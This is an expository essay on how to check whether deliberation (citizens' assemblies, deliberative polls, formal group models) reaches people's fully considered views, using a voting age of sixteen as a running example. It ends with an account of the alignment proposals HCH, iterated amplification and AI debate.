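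Organizers could look for evidence of contraction by starting groups with very different views and measuring whether the gap between them shrinks in every round. Denise, who was torn between a grand piano and a malaria charity, would fail this test. Suppose one Denise starts out wanting to give away 30% of her money and another 50%, and both read the essay before the memoir each time. The gap between them grows from 20 to 30 percentage points in the first round, and eventually the first Denise gives nothing and the second gives everything. If the gap did shrink, that would be evidence of contraction only for the views and rounds the organizers tried.

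A contraction also converges to its own resting point, which may be far from A*. For example, the rule "move halfway towards whatever the briefing recommends" is a contraction with q = 0.5, no matter how bad the briefing is.

### Predictable changes of mind

The direction of the changes is another clue. An ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs as probability theory requires, may expect her confidence in a claim to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Suppose she will hear an expert tomorrow on whether lowering the voting age to sixteen would raise turnout. Her confidence that it would will go to 0.8 if the expert is encouraging and to 0.4 otherwise. If she considers these equally likely, her confidence today should be the average, 0.6. If she considers encouragement 90% likely, it should be 0.76. A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a *martingale*.

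The same reasoning applies to attitudes as well as factual beliefs if a person treats her attitude to a policy as her best estimate of her own A*. If she can foresee that she will be more favourable next week, she should be more favourable now. The smooth record of 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65 looks suspicious on this test, because anyone who could tell that it was heading for 0.70 could have advised her to go there at once. But three rises in a row will happen by chance one time in eight if rises and falls are equally likely, so one such record proves little and the test needs many people or many questions.

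He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied it to language models. A separate model read each piece of reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, the belief it expressed at each step. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for an ideal Bayesian. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model becomes more entrenched in its initial leaning. With a score of 0.1, a gap of 0.5 between two beliefs grows by about 0.05 at each step. He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 under three sets of instructions, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about which papers a conference should accept. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the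 score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, averaging 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on the contested opinions. Instructions to think critically reduced entrenchment on forecasting questions, but not in the other two domains.

On the forecasting questions, the set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts. The researchers did not establish the same link for paper acceptances, perhaps because conference decisions are a noisy standard of correctness. So the test is some guide to accuracy in one domain where accuracy can be measured. But the slope, β₁, can't detect a drift that affects everyone equally. If a slanted briefing raised every participant's view by 0.05, the intercept, β₀, would be 0.05 and β₁ would be zero.

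*Martingale Score* relies on the beliefs a model states in text. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) instead tracks the model's predicted probabilities directly as it conditions on its own earlier outputs. The model gets no outside evidence during this process, so a foreseeable drift in its predictions can't be a response to evidence.

A failure is harder to interpret for people, and for any reasoner with limited time. Unlike the ideal Bayesian, who already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, a real participant has to work them out. If she absorbs half of the remaining briefing each day, her attitude may drift steadily towards her A*, and an observer who had read the whole briefing could predict each move. The reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed has a version of the martingale property, since its probability today roughly matches what it expects its later probability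 to be. But the match becomes close only over time, and a faster observer may still foresee changes that the reasoner can't. Predictable drift is therefore a good reason to keep deliberating, but it doesn't show that the deliberation is going the wrong way.

Passing the test means even less, because someone who never changes her mind passes. Denise also passes if she chooses each text by coin toss, even though she ends up at one of the extremes.

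### New people, new orders and more time

Organizers who can't calculate q for an assembly can rerun the deliberation with new people from the same population or with the arguments in a different order. Groups will differ somewhat by chance. If individual attitudes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 randomly chosen people will typically differ from the population's average by about 0.03, so two groups that finish 0.04 apart are no cause for concern. If they finish 0.20 apart, something other than random selection probably influenced the result, such as the moderators, the order of the speakers or a persuasive participant. In that case, one group's answer can't stand for what the public would think. Reversing only the order would show how much of the difference is due to order.

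Matching results rule out large effects on the average from whatever the organizers varied, but individuals may still have reached their views by accident. Two large groups of people like Denise, all choosing their reading by coin toss, would both average about 0.5, though nearly every member would eventually be close to 0 or 1. Researchers who repeat citizens' juries therefore need to look at the spread of individual views as well as the average.

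Extending a deliberation tests whether it stopped too early. If the average moves from 0.55 to 0.45 over two more weekends, 0.55 was not the procedure's limit. The later figure isn't necessarily nearer to A*, since the participants may have grown tired or started deferring to a confident member. If the average stays at 0.55, they may have reached a stable view or run out of new material. Organizers can better tell these apart if they use the extra time to hear new witnesses, preferably ones chosen by a critic of the original briefing.

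### Five assemblies with the same wrong answer

Suppose that the public's average A* on votes at sixteen is 0.40, but the standard briefing leaves out important research, and this omission raises every assembly's answer by 0.15. Five assemblies finish close together, at 0.54, 0.56, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.53. A statistician who treated these as independent measurements would report an average of 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.57, which excludes the true value of 0.40.

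The result of each run has three components:

result = A* + b + e

Here b is the shared bias and e is the random variation between runs. Averaging many runs gets rid of e and leaves A* + b. An average of 0.55 fits equally well with an A* of 0.40 and a bias of 0.15, an A* of 0.55 and no bias, or an A* of 0.70 and a bias of −0.15. No amount of data of this kind can separate A* from b, which statisticians call an identification problem.

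The expected squared error of an average of n runs is b² + σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of e. If b is 0.15 and σ is 0.02, the expected squared error is 0.0229 for one assembly and 0.0225 for a hundred. Running the other ninety-nine assemblies reduces it by less than 2% but makes the organizers much more confident.

A different kind of procedure may have a different bias. Suppose that a deliberative poll, with a briefing written by other authors, finishes at 0.45. The gap of 0.10 means that at least one of the procedures is off by 0.05 or more, but it doesn't show which. In this case both are too high, so averaging them to 0.50 would be less accurate than using the poll's result. A third procedure would add another result, but also another unknown bias.

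If the two procedures had agreed, their biases would have to be about equal. A lack of bias in both would be a natural explanation only if the procedures had little in common that could bias them the same way. A citizens' assembly and an AI mediator may both overlook the same research, despite their differences, if the model was trained on the same newspapers that the briefing's authors read. Agreement between procedures with separate sources and authors is better evidence that neither is biased, though not conclusive.

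### Endorsement and known answers

Organizers can also ask participants whether they stand by their new views, both at the end of the weekend and six months later, and show a summary of the reasons to people who took no part. If many participants disown their conclusions after returning to ordinary company, the weekend's atmosphere probably strongly influenced those conclusions. Participants' continued approval is weaker evidence, as Denise's case illustrates.

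Newcomers don't have this problem, since the deliberation hasn't shaped them. If they accept the result after reading the summary, it is what Yudkowsky calls a short distance from ordinary opinion. If they reject it, the deliberation may have misled the participants, or it may have taught them something that doesn't fit into a summary.

Known-answer tests can reveal a shared bias directly. Suppose an assembly hears competing experts and then estimates turnout at past elections without seeing the official figures, and its estimates are too high by 0.15 on average. If the same bias affected its view on the voting age, the organizers could subtract 0.15 from 0.55 and get the right answer, 0.40.

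This correction depends on the bias being the same for both kinds of question, and the Martingale Scores give reason to doubt that it is. For every combination of model and instructions, the models that reasoned alone became more entrenched on contested opinions than on forecasts, and their average score was nearly three times as high on the opinions. Using the entrenchment measured on forecasts to correct the opinions would have corrected too little. A failed test is easier to interpret. If a group can't get the turnout figures right after hearing experts argue about them, that is reason for little confidence in its judgment on a question that depends on the same figures and has no official answer.

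### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Political scientists can estimate informed opinion statistically, without deliberation. They start with a survey that records people's views, social characteristics and political knowledge. They then model how views vary with knowledge among people with the same social characteristics, and predict what everyone's views would be at the highest level of knowledge.

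Suppose that half the public are parents. Among parents, 30% of the poorly informed and 50% of the well informed favour votes at sixteen, and four in five are poorly informed. Among non-parents, the figures are 50% and 60%, and half are poorly informed. Actual support is then 44.5%. If the poorly informed people in each group favoured the policy at the same rate as the well informed, support would be 55%.

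Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed votes*, used this approach on American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 to test two comforting ideas about voters who know little. One was that they make up for it with shortcuts, and the other was that individual errors cancel out across millions of votes. Bartels's later essay, *How smart is the American voter?*, discusses an example of a shortcut. President Gerald Ford had tried to eat a tamale without taking off the cornhusk, and the political scientist Samuel Popkin had suggested that a candidate's familiarity with a voter's culture was an easy test of whether he could relate to the voter's problems. Bartels replied that neither he nor Popkin knew whether Mexican American voters would have been right to conclude that Ford cared less about their concerns than his rival Ronald Reagan did.

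The 1996 results went against both. An individual's probability of voting for a given candidate differed from the model's fully informed prediction by about ten percentage points on average. Much of this cancelled out in the total, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions in a 2003 book. Later simulations that also accounted for turnout found milder effects. In these, more knowledge would mainly increase turnout and strengthen existing leanings, and the few changed votes would largely cancel out.

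The method assumes that if poorly informed people learned more, their views would come to resemble those of well-informed people of the same age, income and so on. But people who follow politics may differ in ways that the survey doesn't measure, such as a liking for argument or a strong prior commitment that made them curious. Their opinions may also have led them to learn, rather than the reverse. And a quiz about who holds which office only loosely measures whether someone knows what a lower voting age would do.

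These weaknesses are largely unrelated to those of a deliberative poll, such as slanted briefings and domineering participants, so the two methods are useful to compare. If a poll raises support for votes at sixteen from 44% to 56% and the survey model predicts 55%, the agreement is some evidence for the result, although both methods could still miss a consideration that hardly anyone has heard of. If the poll ends at 35%, the briefing may be slanted, informed people may differ from the rest in some unmeasured way, or discussion may change people's views in a way that knowing more facts does not.

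### Errors that outside evidence can reveal

Some parts of a considered view can be checked against something other than another deliberation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, distinguish targets that have an external benchmark from those that don't. Factual accuracy has one because claims can be checked against reality, as when researchers score forecasts against what later happens, but a choice between economic growth and conservation has none. They criticize CEV for lacking such a benchmark, since its standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. They propose goals for training AI systems, but the distinction is just as useful for checking a deliberation.

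A view on the voting age depends partly on facts, such as how many sixteen-year-olds vote where they are allowed to and how often they vote the same way as their parents. Organizers can quiz participants on these facts before and after the weekend and compare the answers with election research. They can also ask participants to predict turnout in a country that is about to lower its voting age, and score the predictions after the election. If participants leave with more false beliefs than they had when they arrived, the deliberation has failed in at least this respect.

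Organizers can also test whether a person's views are consistent. They can ask someone who opposes votes at sixteen because teenagers are immature whether equally immature adults should lose the vote. They can also reword a question without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes. If full consideration would remove contradictions, someone who contradicts herself must be some distance from A* on at least one of the questions. The test doesn't show which answer she would give up, and someone whose views are consistent may still be far from her A* on all of them.

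No outside evidence settles how to weigh young people's independence against their immaturity. Such choices also affect how people use the facts. Kazeev and Phan give the example of advice about education, which an evaluator could score by later earnings, by autonomy or by civic cohesion. All three can be measured, but the measurements don't determine which one matters.

Organizers can still learn how much a participant's view depends on a disputed fact by asking what she would think if the fact were different. Kazeev and Phan consider such questions a real but partial improvement over asking for plain preferences, because people's existing beliefs may influence their answers. A firmer method is to correct the fact and repeat the deliberation. Suppose the assemblies' briefing overstated turnout among young voters, and new assemblies with the right figures finish near 0.47 instead of 0.55.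 The organizers have then found 0.08 of the 0.15 bias. The other 0.07 might come from a missing argument or from how the moderators framed the choice, and the organizers could not detect it from the new results.

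## Mathematical models of deliberating groups

Theorists can't observe the rule that governs how members of an assembly change their minds, so they assume one and work out its consequences. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions, but an organizer can at least ask whether a particular assembly comes close to meeting those assumptions.

### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a committee might reach a common estimate of an unknown quantity. Each member gives a fixed weight to every member, including herself, and her weights add up to 1. In each round she replaces her opinion with the weighted average of everyone's opinions from the round before.

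Suppose that A, B and C are discussing votes at sixteen:

| Member | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Starting opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Their opinions average 0.5 at the start. In the first round, A falls to 0.78, while B and C rise to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. After the second round, A is at 0.73 and the others are at 0.64, and all three eventually settle at 0.70.

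The final opinion is always a weighted average of the starting opinions, and each person's weight in it is her *influence*. A's influence is the sum of the weights that people give her, each multiplied by that person's own influence:

s(A) = 0.8 s(A) + 0.4 s(B) + 0.4 s(C)

Since the three influences add up to 1, s(A) is 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each. The group therefore settles at 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. Although B and C outnumber A and each trusts herself more than she trusts A, A has the most influence, largely because she gives the others' opinions so little weight. If she gave herself a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, her influence would fall to 4/9 and the group would settle at about 0.57.

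To an observer, the deliberation would look well behaved, with the gap between A and the others shrinking by 60% in every round. Whether 0.7 is a better answer than 0.5 depends on how good A's judgement is. If the three are estimating a fact and their errors are independent, an influence of 2/3 is ideal for A when her typical error is half the size of the others'. If all three are instead equally reliable, the expected squared error of the group's answer is 50% larger than if they had averaged their opinions at the start.

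Averaging opinions once can be rational, but repeating it with the same weights usually isn't. In the second round, B hears that C has moved to 0.54 and treats this as new information. But C moved only because of A, whom B has already heard, so B counts A's opinion twice.

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the economists Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when people who average in this way will reach the truth. They assume that each person's starting opinion is the true value plus an independent random error that is zero on average. They call a growing society *wise* if its members' final opinions converge to the true value. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the society grows, because otherwise that person's error never averages out.

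Suppose a chair talks with every member of a group, the members talk only with the chair, and everyone divides her weight equally among herself and the people she talks with. Each person's influence is then proportional to the number of people she listens to, including herself. In a group of 100, the chair listens to 100 people and each of the others listens to two, so the chair's influence is 100/298, or about 34%. In a group of 1,000, it is still 33%. More generally, Golub and Jackson show that a society can't be wise if a small fixed set of people keeps at least some minimum share of everybody's attention, even indirectly. The people who write an assembly's briefing could easily be such a set.

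How quickly a group agrees does not show how accurate its answer is. A group agrees after one round if everyone copies the same person, and also if everyone gives everyone equal weight. In the first case the answer is only as reliable as the person copied, while in the second it is close to the truth if the group is large.

Even a wise society can't correct a shared bias, which the assumption about starting opinions rules out.

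### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest argument for trusting large groups involves no talk at all. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet considered n people voting on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. If each is right with probability r, independently of the others, and n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

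where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If r is above 0.5, P rises towards 1 as the group grows, and if r is below 0.5, P falls towards 0.

The theorem needs independent errors. Suppose instead that everyone reads the same briefing, which misleads its readers two times in five. Each member is right 90% of the time when the briefing is sound, but only 15% of the time when it misleads. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6, but the majority does no better than a single member:

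| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 61% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

In a large group, nearly everything depends on whether the briefing was sound.

Discussion can therefore make every member more reliable but the majority less reliable. Suppose that 101 people, each independently right 60% of the time, talk until they all adopt the same conclusion, which is right 90% of the time. Each member's accuracy rises by 30 percentage points, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%.

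*Voting, deliberation and truth* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad 2016) compares a single vote with a deliberation modelled on the film *Twelve Angry Men*. The jurors have all heard the same evidence, and each has a fixed probability of judging it correctly. After each vote, every juror revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the votes of people she considers reliable. They vote again until they agree. The model leaves out what the jurors say between votes and assumes only that discussion makes them better at judging one another's reliability.

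If the jurors are equally reliable, better than chance and know both facts, they all become certain of whatever the majority believed in the first vote. Deliberation is then as accurate as voting. With eleven jurors who are each right 60% of the time, there is a 25% chance that everyone ends up certain of the wrong verdict.

The votes provide little support for this certainty. If the first vote was six to five, they favour the majority's verdict by odds of only three to two. The jurors become certain because they treat each new round of votes as independent evidence, although the later votes are largely responses to the earlier ones. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad concede that independence is a questionable description of real deliberation but defend it as a standard for rational jurors. That defence is hard to accept, because a rational juror would notice that she was counting the same evidence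 again.

Deliberation has a clearer advantage over voting when some people know more than others. In one set of simulations, two-thirds of the jurors were right 60% of the time and the rest 75%. Deliberation beat voting if the jurors were good enough at judging who was reliable. On a scale from 0 (guessing at random) to 1 (knowing exactly), their initial score had to be above about 0.6 in a group of 15, but only above 0.4 in a group of 33. Below those levels, voting did better. A score of 0.6 isn't very demanding, since it allows a juror's estimate of someone's reliability to be off by as much as 0.4.

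### Who speaks first and who stays silent

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, model a group whose members regard one another as equals and speak one at a time as they try to estimate a number. Whenever someone speaks, every listener moves halfway towards the speaker's current estimate. After everyone has spoken, they go round again in the same order.

The group always reaches a consensus, and earlier speakers influence it more than later ones. By the time the second person speaks, half of her opinion already comes from the first speaker. In a group of three, the first speaker has 4/7 of the influence, the second 2/7 and the third 1/7. If one person starts at 0.9 and the other two at 0.3, the group settles at 0.64 when that person speaks first and at 0.39 when that person speaks last.

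Under this rule, each speaker has twice the influence of the next, so the first speaker has more than half of the total influence in a group of any size. Such a group would fail Golub and Jackson's condition even if it had a thousand members who all respected one another equally.

In computer simulations of groups with unequal members, speaking order still mattered. The group was less likely to settle near a reliable member's opinion if she spoke in the middle or at the end than if she spoke first. But Hartmann and Rafiee Rad found no established empirical evidence of this effect in real groups, only anecdotes. Moving halfway every time is also a crude rule, because a careful listener would remember that the second speaker had just heard the first. Still, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy model people ranking options and find that early speakers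 can have extra influence even when everyone is fully rational. An organizer can easily guard against this by asking everyone to write down an opinion before anyone speaks.

*Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, by the economists Ding and Pivato (2021), models deliberation as an exchange of evidence rather than opinions. Each member wants the group to reach the right answer about a claim, and holds some equally strong pieces of evidence for or against it. Explaining a piece of evidence takes effort, so people do it only when they disagree with the current majority. The deliberation ends when nobody who disagrees has any evidence left to present.

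If everyone disclosed everything, the group would be as reliable as its evidence allowed, but partial disclosure can make it less reliable than no disclosure. Suppose five people are considering whether lowering the voting age to sixteen would raise turnout. Each has read a different study, three suggesting that it would and two that it wouldn't. A straw vote comes out three to two for yes, which matches the balance of the studies. The two dissenters then present their studies. Each of the other three now knows of one study for and two against, and changes her mind. The group is now unanimous for no, and since nobody disagrees, nobody mentions the three studies on the other side.

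The problem arises because both dissenters present before anyone else can respond. If only one presents, the three who had favoured yes each know of one study on each side and become undecided, so the majority of those with an opinion now favours no. One of the undecided therefore presents her own study, which restores the majority for yes. The other dissenter then presents, another of the original three presents her study in reply, and the group ends with yes.

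Ding and Pivato prove that this one-at-a-time procedure always ends with the same decision as full disclosure if no two members hold the same evidence, at least one member's own evidence is evenly balanced, and either the evidence already public is balanced or somebody initially disagrees with it. When all dissenters present at once, Ding and Pivato can guarantee this only under further conditions, including that no more than four members have evidence that leans one way. A moderator could also avoid the failure by asking people who agree with the majority to explain why.

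### Where arguments end

Unlike the models so far, the one that the political scientists Chung and Duggan (2020) present in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* doesn't assume a correct answer. It starts with a set of positions and a finite set of arguments, each of which ranks the positions from best to worst. The rankings stay fixed throughout the discussion.

Suppose the positions are voting ages of 16, 17, 18 and 21, and people know five arguments. The age of 16 ranks highest under two of them, one about young people's independence and one about forming the habit of voting. The age of 17 ranks highest under an argument about school leavers, 18 under one about legal adulthood, and 21 under one about maturity.

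In what Chung and Duggan call *myopic discussion*, a group replaces its current position whenever somebody gives an argument that ranks another position higher. A group debating an age limit might start at 18, move to 16 after an argument about independence, return to 18 after an argument about maturity, and repeat these two steps forever.

*Constructive discussion* adds a consistency rule. Once people have used an argument to adopt a position, they can use it again only for a position ranked higher under that argument. This means they can't cycle forever and must eventually stop at the position ranked highest under one of the arguments. Which position they reach can depend on the order in which they raise positions and arguments, much as Denise's endpoint depended on which text she read first.

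The third form is a *debate* between two people with exactly opposite preferences, who each anticipate the other's replies when choosing their moves. If one wants the lowest possible voting age and the other the highest, the debate ends at 17, whatever age they start from. This is the median of the ages that the five arguments most strongly support, which are 16, 16, 17, 18 and 21. Neither debater can do better against a competent opponent. They reach this compromise without a judge, unlike the AI systems in the debate procedure described earlier.

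Chung and Duggan regard this as an attractive outcome, because it doesn't depend on the path and requires equal concessions from both sides. But it can change when arguments are added to the list. If someone thinks of two more arguments that favour 18, the middle of the list moves to 18. The model gives every argument the same weight, even when two of them are really one argument in different words.

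### Preferences that a majority can add up

Discussion may also help a group that never agrees. Suppose that three voters rank the voting ages 16, 18 and 21 like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 16 |
| 3 | 21 | 16 | 18 |

Two of the three prefer 16 to 18, two prefer 18 to 21, and two prefer 21 to 16. Whichever age the group chooses, a majority would prefer another. This is a *cycle*, which Condorcet also discovered, and it means the group has no majority view for deliberation to find.

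The philosopher Christian List notes that unanimity would remove the problem, but much less agreement is enough. Duncan Black had shown in 1948 that cycles can't occur if preferences are *single-peaked*. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in an order, such as from youngest to oldest, so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Voter 3 breaks this pattern because she likes 21 best and 18 least. If discussion persuades her that 18 is closer to what she wants than 16, her ranking becomes 21, 18, 16. Each voter still has a different favourite, but 18 now beats both alternatives.

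In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested whether deliberation has this effect by comparing participants' rankings before and after deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along one common order, which rises from two-thirds to 100% in the example. In the polls, this share also rose after deliberation, with larger increases on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Growing agreement about the best option didn't account for the whole increase.

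In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated participants who revise their rankings after hearing one another and who may regard some options as equally good. The rankings tended to become *single-plateaued*, so that a person could have several equally good favourites next to one another in the order. This also helps a majority form a coherent preference. The usual explanation is that people who talk come to agree on what the issue is about, but Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that such agreement doesn't explain their result. They also found that when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation could produce incoherent group preferences.

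Even when deliberation makes preferences single-peaked, they need not be closer to what people would want on full consideration. A briefing that presents the voting age purely as a question of maturity would encourage everyone to compare the options on a single scale. Someone who would otherwise have asked whether sixteen-year-olds should vote only in local elections might never think of it, and the majority's view would be clearer because the briefing had left out other considerations.

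### Questions of fact and questions of value

In these models, when a question has a right answer, more deliberation helps most if people start with different evidence, share it whichever side it favours, can tell who is well informed, and avoid counting the same opinion twice. If they have all read the same briefing or defer to whoever spoke first, further rounds mainly make them more certain.

The least plausible assumption for a question of value is that everyone's opinion is an imperfect estimate of the same number. Suppose that A, B and C had already reflected fully before they met, so that 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 are their full-consideration attitudes. Repeated averaging moves all three people away from those attitudes to 0.7. A's extra influence might be justified if the question were factual and she knew more, but here it only means that her values count four times as much as B's.

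Reliable people are also harder to recognize on questions of value. Jurors can learn whose factual judgements to trust by comparing past estimates with what turned out to be true, but there is no such record for values, and people may just trust those who agree with them. Ding and Pivato's result assumes that members disagree only because they have seen different evidence, so full disclosure would make them unanimous. People who disagree about how much young people's independence matters could read every study and still disagree as much as before.

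A modified form of the jury theorem can hold even when there is no single correct answer. Suppose that, on full consideration, 60% of a large public would support lowering the voting age to sixteen and 40% would oppose it, and that each person votes in line with her own A* 70% of the time, independently of the others. Support is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, so the majority decides as it would on full consideration. Deliberation that raised the 70% would make this result more secure.

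But the errors on the two sides have to be roughly balanced. If the 60% who would end up in favour vote in line with their A* only 60% of the time, and the 40% who would end up against do so 90% of the time, support is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%, and the majority votes against. A briefing that left out the best argument for votes at sixteen could have this effect, and inviting more people to read it would only make the wrong result more likely.

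## Proofs about amplification and debate

Amplification and debate are meant to extend one person's judgement to questions that the person couldn't answer alone. Both have exact definitions, so theorists can prove things about them that they can't prove about a citizens' assembly.

### A person consulting copies of himself

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it with access to the machine. HCH is the whole resulting process, in which each question goes to a simulated Hugh who can put questions to a machine of his own, and so on without end.

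Suppose that each Hugh has an hour and the top one wants to know whether sixteen-year-olds should have the vote. A tree with two levels below him might work like this:

1. The top Hugh asks one copy how much sixteen-year-olds would gain from having the vote, and another how much elections would suffer, each on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. The first copy asks two more copies how many sixteen-year-olds would vote and how often they would disagree with their parents. They look up studies and answer 60% and 50%. He concludes that 30% would vote and add a view their parents don't share, and he rates the gain at 6.
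3. The second copy asks how much less sixteen-year-olds know about politics than eighteen-year-olds, and what share of the voters they would be. The answers are "a little" and 2%, so he rates the harm at 2.
4. The top Hugh weighs gain and harm equally and converts the difference into an attitude between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 + (6 − 2)/20 = 0.7.

Seven Hughs have worked for an hour each. If the top Hugh had counted harm three times as heavily as gain, he would have ended at 0.5.

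Christiano called HCH the best way he had to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems. The definition is attractive because it requires no theory of good reflection, only a fact about what Hugh would do with a question and a machine. Christiano's 2012 formalization allowed one simulated person to think for an enormous time, whereas HCH divides a potentially vast amount of thinking among copies who each think only briefly.

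A commenter asked what HCH could achieve with a ten-level tree in which each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That tree has about 1.1 billion people, who would do three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass one another pointers, but he said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether a huge number of people working for a day each can replace one person who studies for years, and the definition of HCH doesn't resolve that.

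### Definitions that many answers satisfy

If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and nobody does any work. Another commenter suggested that Hugh should answer what he can and otherwise ask only simpler questions. The copies at the bottom then answer without help, and each answer above follows from the ones below.

Without such a rule, the definition can become circular. Suppose Hugh asks the machine the voting-age question itself and settles halfway between the machine's answer, x, and his own first impression, 0.4. The machine has to give the answer Hugh would give, so x = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5x. The only solution is 0.4, so Hugh has gained nothing by asking. If he trusts the machine completely, the equation becomes x = x, and every answer satisfies it.

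An answer that is consistent with itself in this way is a *fixed point*, and some fixed points could be very strange. A commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into giving the same answer. Such an answer would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, specifying the human isn't enough to determine HCH. He thought that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one on its own.

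### Versions that someone could build

The bounded versions replace the perfect machine with one that could be built. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, whose answers are imperfect. If P predicted HCH directly, it would instead be estimating the conclusion of the whole infinite tree. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to implement. He also described versions based on a prediction market and on an AI system that tries to get the highest evaluation from a human who has consulted it.

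None of these can be more capable than the algorithm or market it is built on. Christiano didn't know whether they would be equally capable, or whether they would keep reflecting the person's judgement. If Hugh ignores advice he can't understand, he protects his values but gets less help from the machine.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method, *iterated amplification*. A human H works with several copies of a model X. H splits a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and H combines the answers. Training goes through a cycle:

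1. X starts by answering at random, so the team can answer only the questions that H could answer alone.
2. The developers train X to predict the team's answers. This step is often called *distillation*, because X learns to produce at once what the team produced in several steps.
3. H works with the improved X, and the team can now answer slightly harder questions.
4. The developers train X on these answers, and the cycle continues.

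*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering questions with access to a model M. It defines the simplest form of amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). The target therefore improves along with the model. Christiano and his co-authors train a model X with help from a human H. To save H's time, they also train a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. If all goes well, they write, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

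### How errors grow

X is always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitates. Christiano and colleagues point out that the team needs several correct answers from X to answer one harder question correctly, so accuracy tends to fall as questions have to be split into more levels of subquestions.

Suppose that each question splits into three, and that whoever answers a question makes a mistake of their own 1% of the time, independently of the others. The result depends on how the answers combine:

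| Levels below the top | Questions in the tree | Top answer right if it needs all three subanswers | Top answer right if it needs any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 99% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 99% |

In the last column, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, however deep the tree becomes. A little redundancy is enough to keep errors from accumulating, as long as the copies don't share a bias.

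*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a related result for long chains of reasoning. At each step, a model proposes several continuations, critics discard unsound ones, and repeated comparisons pick a winner. A chain of L steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the chance of error at each step is at most δ/L. An error rate of 1 in 20,000 per step is therefore enough for a 95% chance of completing 1,000 steps. Repeated comparisons can reach this rate for the same reason that large juries do well in Condorcet's theorem. If a single comparison is right 60% of the time, a majority of about 500 independent ones is reliable enough. On questions of value, though, there are no known answers to check whether the comparisons are right more than half the time.

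Splitting a task does have one advantage over a single long train of thought. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a subtask passes on its answer but discards its working, so a mistake in the working can do harm only if it affects the answer.

### The debate game

In *debate*, a second AI system takes over the job of finding mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, users can take a system's first answer without running the debate.

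Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best answer. The judge sees only the one line of argument that the two sides think will decide the result, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

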